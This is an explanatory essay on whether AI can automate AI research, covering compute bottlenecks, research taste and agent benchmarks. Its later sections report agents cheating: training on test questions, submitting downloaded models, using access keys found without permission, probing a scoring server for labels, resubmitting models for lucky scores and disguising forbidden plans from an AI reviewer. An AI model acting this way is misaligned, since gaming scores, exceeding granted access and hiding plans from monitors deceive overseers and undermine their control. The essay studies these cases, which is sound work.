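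The agent with the record did better on three problems and worse on two. On those two, it kept to approaches in the record while the other agent found something better. When Liu and colleagues repeated the two problems with an older, weaker model, the agent with the record did better on both. A log of failures can apparently replace some experience, though a stronger model may need to know when to ignore it. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, Wang (2026) also found that a shared bank of failed attempts let agents solve physics problems that agents without one had failed to solve.

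Logs contain only what someone recorded. *Notes2Skills* (2026), which turns scientists' laboratory notes into instructions for agents, does not claim to recover "expertise that the scientist never recorded". In the mathematics case, a log would show that a researcher opened forty wrong answers before training anything, but not why. A model could still learn to examine wrong answers before training if hundreds of logs showed that doing so saved time. Logs are also becoming more complete, because researchers now direct agents in writing, and their corrections and rejections are stored with the results.

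### Lessons from a run that nobody can repeat

For the largest models, even a perfect log would contain few examples, because a full pretraining run takes months and most teams can afford only one. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a 30-billion-parameter model, describes a run that used hundreds of thousands of hours of chip time, so the team could not repeat it with one thing changed. Most ideas for improving such a run never get a full test.

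Small models can answer some questions cheaply. Researchers often train a series of them, fit a curve to the results and extend it to predict how a large model will perform. But small choices in fitting the curve change the prediction, and the method assumes that only size changes between the runs. In practice, the data, network design and software may all change too. *No Second Run* argues that a small-scale study able to settle a question involving several of these changes at once would cost as much as the large run.

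The project's results show how hard it is to learn a general lesson this way. The team ran two pilots before the main run. After the same amount of training data, the first pilot averaged 47.78 across 22 tests, the second 51.96 and the main run 56.83. The data and the recipe both changed between runs, so the scores do not show how much each contributed to the nine-point gain.

If large training runs are few, whoever learns most from each one has an advantage, and people are good at learning from few examples. This may be the strongest argument for keeping experienced researchers, but it depends on people learning more from each run than AI does. People also have few large runs to learn from, since nobody has trained hundreds of models at the largest scale. A researcher with ten years of experience gained most of it on smaller models with older designs, and some of those lessons will no longer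 be true.

One run also produces far more evidence than a team can read. In the second pilot, agents noticed that two layers of the network were sending far too much work to some of their parts and too little to others, although the average over all layers looked normal. They traced problems like this to causes in the software, the data or the training settings, and resolved five of them in about a month. Tests of the software and the data are easy to repeat even when the full run is not. The team also kept a shared record of causes it had ruled out, so that nobody would investigate them again. People designed this arrangement and worked alongside the agents, so the pilot is better evidence that AI can extract lessons from a large run than that it can manage one alone.

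Another reply is that agents can make up for the shortage by running many small experiments. On small, quickly scored problems, the best model in *TasteVal* already needs less compute than human experts. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four agents post-trained a small base model without research advice from people. In 104 hours, they ran 500 jobs and brought the model to an average of 67.3 on six tests, compared with 66.5 for the maker's own post-trained version.

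That is an impressive result in post-training, where experiments are relatively cheap. But the agents rarely checked whether the answers in their data were correct, though they often caught examples in the wrong format or of the wrong length. All four also chose the same public dataset within the first hour and tested few alternatives. Bisht and colleagues found similar convergence when they asked 12 models from four companies for scientific hypotheses. They suspect that training models to give answers people prefer pushes them towards consensus. Running ten times as many experiments would not help much if they all tested variations on one idea.

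### Problems that come without a score

People chose the problem in all of the experiments above. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This works well when a computer can score the answer, but there is no obvious way to score the choice of a problem. In an example from Bisht and colleagues, a program can search for battery materials that conduct ions well, but someone first has to decide whether conductivity, safety or ease of manufacture is what currently limits batteries.

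They also worry that AI will draw science towards problems that are easy to measure. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while AI adoption narrowed the range of topics by nearly 5 per cent. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), an essay on social science, adds that an AI system cannot tell whether leading scholars find a question interesting or stale. People learn this over years of conversations and rejected papers.

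The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sets out the sceptics' position that research taste and problem selection would do most to drive rapid self-improvement, and that current systems "demonstrably lack" both. But it also describes a first attempt at a formal theory of what makes a task interesting. In this theory, a task's value depends on how much it is likely to help a system find shorter descriptions of its data later. Such a theory might eventually be used to score tasks, although nobody has yet shown that it picks good problems in AI research.

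A more practical reply is that a company could train a model on its own past projects, scoring each by its eventual benefit. AI companies are better placed to do this than battery scientists, because they can measure whether a new model is better. But the scores would be late, few and hard to interpret. A good project can fail because of a software bug, and a company never finds out what its rejected projects would have achieved.

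The company might also measure the wrong benefit. According to *No Second Run*, the aim of pretraining is a base model that will improve a lot in post-training, and no single test measures that. A team can raise current scores by mixing in question-and-answer examples too early, which may leave less room for improvement later. The project therefore gave unfinished versions of its model a small amount of post-training and measured how much they improved. It also built tests for jobs that people used to do by intuition, such as finding websites worth collecting text from, and agents then used those tests to improve their methods.

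So some decisions have no score only because nobody has built one yet. This weakens the claim that AI can never be trained to make these judgements, but it also gives experienced researchers the new job of deciding what the score should measure. AI could take over that job too if it learned from enough cases in which a measure turned out to be misleading.

### What expertise adds in coding sessions

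Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the important decisions in each session and recorded who made them. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as what code to write.

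Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, whatever their profession. An accountant who could not program might count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce. A success counted as verified if the user got what they wanted and there was firm evidence of it, such as code that passed its tests.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
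| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

The figures compare sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject. Each instruction from an expert also led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice. Knowing the subject is clearly associated with better results, especially when something goes wrong. But most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate. If the same were true of AI research, a competent researcher with an agent might do nearly as well as a highly experienced one, and that gap would be too small to support the case that experienced judgement stays necessary.

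The study does not report results for AI researchers separately, so it cannot show whether this is true of AI research. A typical session has about four exchanges, while a research decision may take months to prove right or wrong. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code. The ratings of expertise and success also come from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. The 70 per cent figure shows who made the plans but not who could have made them.

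Anthropic suggests watching whether expertise makes less difference as models improve, because that would mean models were starting to supply the judgement users now bring. Testing this in AI research would require following novices and experts through whole projects, with the same agent and compute, and then checking whose changes still helped in a larger model.

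## The case that computing power matters more than insight

Suppose a laboratory's chips run experiments day and night, and more experiments are waiting in a queue. If agents replaced the researchers and worked just as well but a hundred times faster, the queue would grow, but results would arrive at the same rate. People who think computing power matters more than insight believe that AI research is close to this situation and that automating researchers would therefore bring little benefit.

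*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took up about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. Companies would hardly use so much compute on experiments if researchers could work out the answers by thinking. Toner and colleagues point out that in many fields even the best experts have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next. But a company that chose its experiments badly could use just as large a share of its compute on them, so the high share does not show that choosing them well is unimportant.

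### Faster researchers, same chips

The simplest version of the argument uses Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on planning, coding and analysis and 20 spent waiting for training runs. If AI does the 80 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, 71 per cent of them spent waiting, and the speed-up is about 3.6. Making the AI another ten times faster saves only about seven more days and raises the speed-up to 4.8, and no further increase in the AI's speed could raise it above five.

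This calculation assumes that the waiting time stays the same. A team with spare chips could run ten projects side by side and wait for all of them at once. Without spare chips, the projects share one queue, and the wait depends on how many chip-hours each one needs.

A good researcher can reduce that number. In the mathematics case, starting by reading the wrong answers ruled out the marking script without using any chips. An agent that did this routinely would shorten the part of the project that is held fixed in the calculation.

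### Taste and compute multiply

In a better model, progress is the number of experiments multiplied by the average value of each. If a laboratory runs 100 experiments a month and learns something useful from one in ten, it gets ten lessons a month. It could get 20 by doubling its chips or by choosing experiments that are useful twice as often. If the chips are already busy, agents that only prepare experiments faster increase neither the number of experiments nor their average value.

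In this model, doubling taste doubles progress regardless of the amount of compute. But a laboratory that cannot get more chips can only improve its taste, and a researcher who doubles the value of its experiments helps it as much as doubling its chips would.

When good ideas are limited, taste matters even more to a laboratory short of compute. Suppose there are 1,000 possible changes to a training recipe and 50 of them would help. A laboratory that picks at random finds a helpful change in one of every 20 tests. A laboratory with good taste finds one in every five tests, until it has found all 50.

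| Changes the laboratory can test | Helpful changes found at random | Helpful changes found with good taste |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 500 | 25 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

Good taste quadruples what the laboratory finds when it has compute for only 100 tests, but adds nothing when it has compute for all 1,000. So if compute is scarce, taste is valuable. Scarce compute is a good reason to expect little from agents that merely work faster, but it raises the value of agents that choose tests better than people do.

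Research taste can make up for a shortage of chips only up to a point. An agent could think of many experiments and run only the most promising. If the value of its ideas follows a bell curve and it always recognises the best one, the best of 10 ideas will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical idea, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in the number of ideas adds less than the one before, and no real agent recognises the best idea every time. An agent that builds on its earlier ideas might do better.

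Taste also depends on compute, because researchers develop it largely by seeing how experiments turn out, and a laboratory that runs few experiments gives them little to learn from.

### Can research labour replace compute?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. At 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

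With equal weights for compute *C* and labour *L*, the usual formula for research effort is (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If compute stays fixed and AI multiplies the labour, the formula gives these results.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
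| 0 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | No limit |

The elasticity makes a moderate difference for a tenfold increase in labour but an enormous one for a millionfold increase, so it matters a great deal in the debate over whether AI research could speed itself up without new chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that if experiments and insight are complements, the speed-up could last only until compute became the limit. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research and could only point to other parts of the economy, where complements are common.

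In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first estimate of how easily AI companies can substitute compute for researchers. They collected staff numbers, wages, training compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so they could measure how much more compute companies used per employee as its relative price fell. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

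Researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and those experiments need more compute as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu changed their analysis to count these experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, so the inputs look like almost perfect complements.

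The two results differ because the price of raw compute fell relative to wages, while the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. That growing share suggests that compute can replace researchers if it was getting cheaper, but that companies cannot do without it if it was getting more expensive.

Whitfill and Wu do not decide between the two versions. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and it did. The raw-compute result also depends on how they calculated compute prices. With another method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes.

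Another weakness is that they had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the Epoch AI estimate for the same year, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, although the two sources may separate research from training differently. The method uses only changes over time, so a constant error would not matter. But if the ratio changed, both results could be wrong, especially the one for large experiments, because the assumption effectively fixes the number of large experiments each company could run.

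*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote with Cunningham and others, calls these findings inconclusive. It proposes an experiment in which companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If compute were the limit, doubling the researchers alone would add very little.

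### What small experiments can teach

The two estimates reflect a disagreement about whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls this a crux in the debate over whether AI research could speed itself up. If small experiments are enough, a fixed set of chips can run many of them.

There is some evidence that small experiments are not enough to identify better training methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in pretraining reduce the compute needed for a given result about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain might come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. A laboratory that tested such a change on a small model might see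 almost no benefit and drop it.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for a given experiment. That helps a laboratory repeat last year's experiments. But as Whitfill and Wu note, the same algorithms also make the largest models more capable, so they do not change how many experiments of the largest size the laboratory can run.

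A more promising way out is to get better at extrapolating from small experiments. If a laboratory can reliably predict a large model's behaviour from runs a thousandth of the size, it can do 1,000 useful experiments with the computing power of one large run. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability as fixed, but it is a research skill that consists largely of knowing which small results to trust. If AI became much better at it than people, a laboratory would gain as much as it would from buying more chips, even if large experiments and labour were perfect complements.

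### How much faster labour would double progress

In April 2026, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, came to very different conclusions about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's staff had estimated that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. In the document published with the model, the company said it thought this gain less than doubled the pace of overall progress, partly because researchers still have to check that promising ideas work at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than fourfold, or about 40 times.

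Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that research labour would have to go about five times faster to double the overall speed of AI progress. Its formula for the speed of research on algorithms is labour speed^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour goes four times faster and compute stays the same, that research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times faster. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect, so overall progress goes about 1.75 times faster. To double overall progress, research on algorithms would have to go 2.5 times faster, because ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2, and that would require labour to go about 5.3 times faster.

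The answer depends heavily on the exponent for labour, and Redwood Research also considers values of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. Anthropic did not publish the value it used, but an exponent of about 0.25 would produce its estimate if the rest of the formula stayed the same.

| Exponent for labour | Labour speed needed to double progress | Origin of the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | Redwood Research's higher alternative |
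| 0.55 | 5.3 times | Redwood Research's best guess |
| 0.3 | 21 times | Redwood Research's lower alternative |
| 0.25 | 39 times | Chosen to match Anthropic's estimate |

The formula also assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which Redwood Research thinks is about right for less than 30-fold increases. With an elasticity of 0.67 and equal weights, labour would have to go about 14 times faster to double overall progress. With an elasticity of 0.5, no labour speedup would be enough to double it.

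Anthropic and Redwood Research may also mean different things by a speed-up. Redwood Research means how much faster all employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to do equally well without AI. Its rough guess for Mythos Preview was 1.55 times, which under the formula makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Staff could truthfully report a much larger figure if they meant how much longer their current tasks would take without AI, since they may do some of those tasks only because AI has made them easy.

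Self-reports can also be too high. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work. METR suspects this is because its staff know of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

If Anthropic meant that its survey answers would have to reach 40, Redwood Research has no objection. Both estimates could then be right, because a reported 40 might correspond to a true speed-up of about five. But the reported four would be weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's research is going.

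### Agents need chips too

Running agents also takes compute, and a chip that runs an agent cannot train a model at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Even if experiments needed no compute, a laboratory could still run short of chips for its automated researchers.

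*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a shortage of compute for running AI agents and deliberately leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments. In the model, as AI learns to do more kinds of research task, a fixed stock of chips must cover more work. Progress can keep accelerating only if the compute needed to run each agent also falls fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling required.

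Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. In another 37 per cent, AI learned new tasks fast enough but did not become efficient fast enough. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability, because the inputs are very uncertain. Adding a limit on experiments would probably lower that share. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research, and their estimate of the returns to research effort fell to about a third of its previous value, below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

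Cunningham and colleagues tried to check whether such an acceleration has already begun. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1: how much algorithms improve with research effort, how much research effort grows with AI's capabilities, and how much those capabilities grow with better algorithms. They estimate 1 for the effect of effort on algorithms and 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capabilities, so the effect of capabilities on research effort would have to exceed about 0.15.

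They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each extra point, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, would have to raise research effort by 15 per cent. Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. If AI's help to researchers grew over that period from nothing to the fourfold boost Anthropic reports, each point added about 9 per cent on average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the average lower. But they think each point has been adding more recently, so the newest models could be closer to the 15 per cent threshold than the average suggests.

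## Experiments in which AI had to improve the training of a model

Researchers can test what AI can contribute to AI research by giving an agent a model, some chips and a goal, and comparing its results with what people have achieved. This gives more direct evidence than productivity surveys and capability indices. Five tests of this kind differ mainly in how much the organisers decided in advance. The agent's task ranges from making existing training code run faster, in the most restricted test, to inventing a new way of training, in the most open one.

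### Making training code faster

Whenever Anthropic releases a new Claude model, it gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

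The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result does not mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times faster. If, for example, a chip spends 1 per cent of its time on useful work with the starting code and 52 per cent with Claude's version, the code runs 52 times faster. But engineers may have worked for months on the code for a large training run, and it might already keep the chips doing useful work 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 52 per cent would make the run only 1.3 times faster, even though Claude's code would be just as good.

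Anthropic gives the same warning and considers the comparison between models more informative than the multiple itself. The comparison with people is weaker because Anthropic says how long a person needs for a fourfold gain, but not how much the same person would gain in a week, and it gives no time limit for Claude.

The test also requires little insight. Claude finds out almost immediately whether a change made the code faster, and it learns from the checks whether the change broke anything. It can make a lot of progress by trying changes and keeping the ones that work.

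### Post-training a small model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) gives agents a job closer to that of the team in the mathematics case. An agent gets a small base model, one test on which to improve it, and ten hours with a single H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for training. It can search the web but must find its own data and write its own code. Four base models and seven tests make 28 tasks.

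In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a base model from Google to write short Python programs. It gathered about 203,000 examples, filtered out any that resembled the test questions and started training. Almost six hours later, the training timed out when it was 38 per cent complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and raised the model's test score from 0 to 29 per cent, then used 30,000 and reached 37 per cent. It recovered well, but it had lost more than half its time to the first attempt, which it could have avoided by roughly estimating how long the training would take.

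Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 across all the tasks, compared with 7.5 for the untrained models and 51.1 for the versions that their makers had post-trained. These averages give more weight to tests on which the makers' post-training adds least. The agent taught the models less than the rise from 7.5 to 23.2 suggests. Base models often fail a test because they do not answer in the required format, and a few solved examples in the prompt raise their average to 18.1 without any training.

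| Test | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Best agent, March 2026 | Best agent, November 2026 | Makers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 5.1 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| School mathematics | 45.0 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 22.6 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Programming | 31.5 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Function calling | 1.7 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
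| Creative writing | 7.2 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Health advice | 19.1 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 18.1 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

In March, the best agent's entire lead over untrained models with examples in the prompt came from function calling, which means writing a request to another program in exactly the right form. On the other six tests taken together, ten hours of training did no better than the examples.

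Function calling is also where agents first outscored the companies' own trained models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. But Google was building a general-purpose assistant, while the agent could train for one test at the expense of everything else. The score was also unusually high for this agent, which averaged 31 per cent on function calling across all base models and runs.

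By November, agents had improved on every test. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports a comparison in which its own system scored highest, at 39.0, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's standard harness, at 36.2. In March, the best agents had closed 36 per cent of the gap between the untrained models' score of 7.5 and the score of the companies' versions. By November, they had closed 72 per cent.

Part of that gain came from better research habits. According to *TrainExplorer*, agents tend to refine the first training strategy they think of, and to change the data and the training settings in the same experiment, so they cannot tell which change mattered. TrainExplorer starts from a list of strategies drawn from over 300 papers, changes one component at a time and uses what it learns in later rounds. With the same underlying model, Claude Code scored 31.7. On the smallest base model, TrainExplorer's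 score fell from 37.8 to 34.2 when it did not separate the components, and to 32.5 when it did not have the list of strategies. Finding out why a score changed therefore seems to help even when only the score counts, although this evidence comes from a single base model.

PostTrainBench's main weakness is that no human researcher has attempted its tasks under the same conditions. The companies' versions took thousands of chip-hours and had to perform well on a wide range of tasks. An agent may therefore lose to them only because it had too little compute, and any agent that beats them had an easier goal. The four agents in *Athanor* matched a company's own post-training, but they had 104 hours instead of ten.

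Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a finished model they had downloaded, or generating data without permission using access keys they had come across. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check for the first two kinds of cheating, and gave any run it flagged the score of the untrained model.

### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

The third test left the choice of method entirely to the AI. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and nobody knows how to do this reliably. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave a small-scale version of this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6.

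A weak model plays the part of the human supervisor. It looks at pairs of chatbot replies and labels the better one, often wrongly. A stronger model then has to learn from these labels, without seeing the correct ones. The agents' score was the share of the performance gap that they recovered:

(strong model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

For example, if the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70 per cent has recovered half the gap.

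Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers as a comparison, and recovered 23 per cent at best. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

Some of the ideas that worked were ones Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. In one, the agent compared the strong model's internal representations of the examples to find similar ones. An example's label was probably right if similar examples had the same label. The agent trained the strong model on the half of the data that looked most reliable by this and three related measures, and recovered 75 per cent of the gap.

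The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They started with the researchers' code for the earlier methods, so they could build on the week's work. At eight hours a day, the two researchers worked for about 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, which let them adapt to the test itself. Some worked out the correct labels for examples by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose.

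Besides the problem and the score, Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on the same few approaches, such as training the model on its own answers. They also improved more slowly and ended with a lower score.

To test whether the methods worked on more than one dataset, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and programming data. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the method. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in Import AI (2026), the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in programming. The other method worked in mathematics but failed in programming.

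Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The method had recovered 78 per cent of the gap in the original test, less than the record-setting one. It depended on the strong model having fairly clear preferences between two replies, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they asked for the preferences too crudely. Nobody has shown that the agents' ideas transfer, though one failed attempt with one method is not much evidence that they cannot.

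### How identical runs create a false gain

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents also ran the same training method several times with different random seeds (numbers that fix the chance factors in a run), kept the best model and used it to train the next one. Picking the best seed can make a useless method look effective.

Suppose a standard recipe scores 40.0 on average, and an agent adds a step that does nothing. It trains the model ten times and gets these scores:

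39.1, 40.6, 38.7, 41.8, 40.2, 39.5, 40.9, 38.9, 40.1, 40.2

The average is exactly 40.0, so the new step has no effect. But if the agent reports only the fourth run, the step appears to add 1.8 points. That would be 30 per cent of the gain from a real innovation that raises the score by 6 points.

If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score from several runs will exceed the true score, on average, by the following amounts.

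| Identical runs | Average false gain, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

Twice the noise would double every figure. Training the chosen method again with new seeds, and ignoring the run that led to its selection, easily exposes the false gain. In the example, the new runs would average about 40.0. Comparing the best of ten runs of the new recipe with the best of ten runs of the old one would also remove the false gain.

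An honest agent can make the same mistake. If it tries 100 ideas that have no effect, the best one will still look 2.5 points better than the standard recipe, so the agent needs to repeat that run before accepting the result.

### Agents' methods against experts' ideas

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, inventing facts, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

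Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method they proposed could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method counted only if it did not significantly harm the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured what fraction of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined these fractions using the geometric mean, so agents had to make progress on every test to score above 0. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on one test, 50 per cent on another and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 43 per cent.

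For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, each had written a paper on at least one of the failures, and they could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas. For each of the seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, which took them 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

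But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and saw a score every time. The scoring rule makes this difference matter more, because a researcher whose idea did nothing on one of the tests got zero, although seeing that result might have suggested an easy fix. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. The agents' winning score also tends to be too high because it is the best of many noisy results. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison of people and agents, and the result mostly shows that 150 attempts with feedback beat a few attempts without any.

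The methods themselves seem to work. For each of the ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of them also held in longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. When agents had only one test to improve on, their methods did not generalise, so people contributed a good deal by choosing several different tests.

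Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times with a researcher's idea as the starting point and 30 times without one, and the results were about the same. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. Different starting directions did help a lot in the weak-to-strong project, but those directions were vague. When Wen and colleagues gave agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, the agents did much worse. Both projects suggest that a detailed proposal is not much use to an agent that can quickly test its own ideas.

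Every run, with or without a human idea, began with a survey of published research. In single runs on the tendency to agree with users, removing the survey reduced the share of the gap that the agents closed from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. The agents also stayed close to the literature, and 98 per cent of their methods for that failure were versions of one published approach. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues made agents discard any idea that an AI judge considered unoriginal. The winning methods were then rated more novel than the human ideas and scored at least as well as before. In the longer conversations, one of these methods did much better than its conventional counterpart and the other did worse.

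Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, agents built training data that imitated a test, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their proposals. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three attempts for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

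In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65 per cent, using only about 2,400 examples. The released version scores 72 per cent. This trial provides better evidence than the Sonnet 4 trial that agents' work can carry over to large models. However, the agent had been optimising for the same audit that produced the 65 per cent score, and Chen and colleagues warn that the result does not extend to alignment as a whole.

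### Rediscovering an invention

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave agents a harder task. Their test for Epoch AI, InnovationEval, required agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one they had never seen. The published technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026).

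SDPO addresses a weakness in reinforcement learning. The usual method encourages or discourages a whole attempt according to its score, so if a program fails because one of its fifty lines is wrong, training discourages the other forty-nine too. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from that problem.

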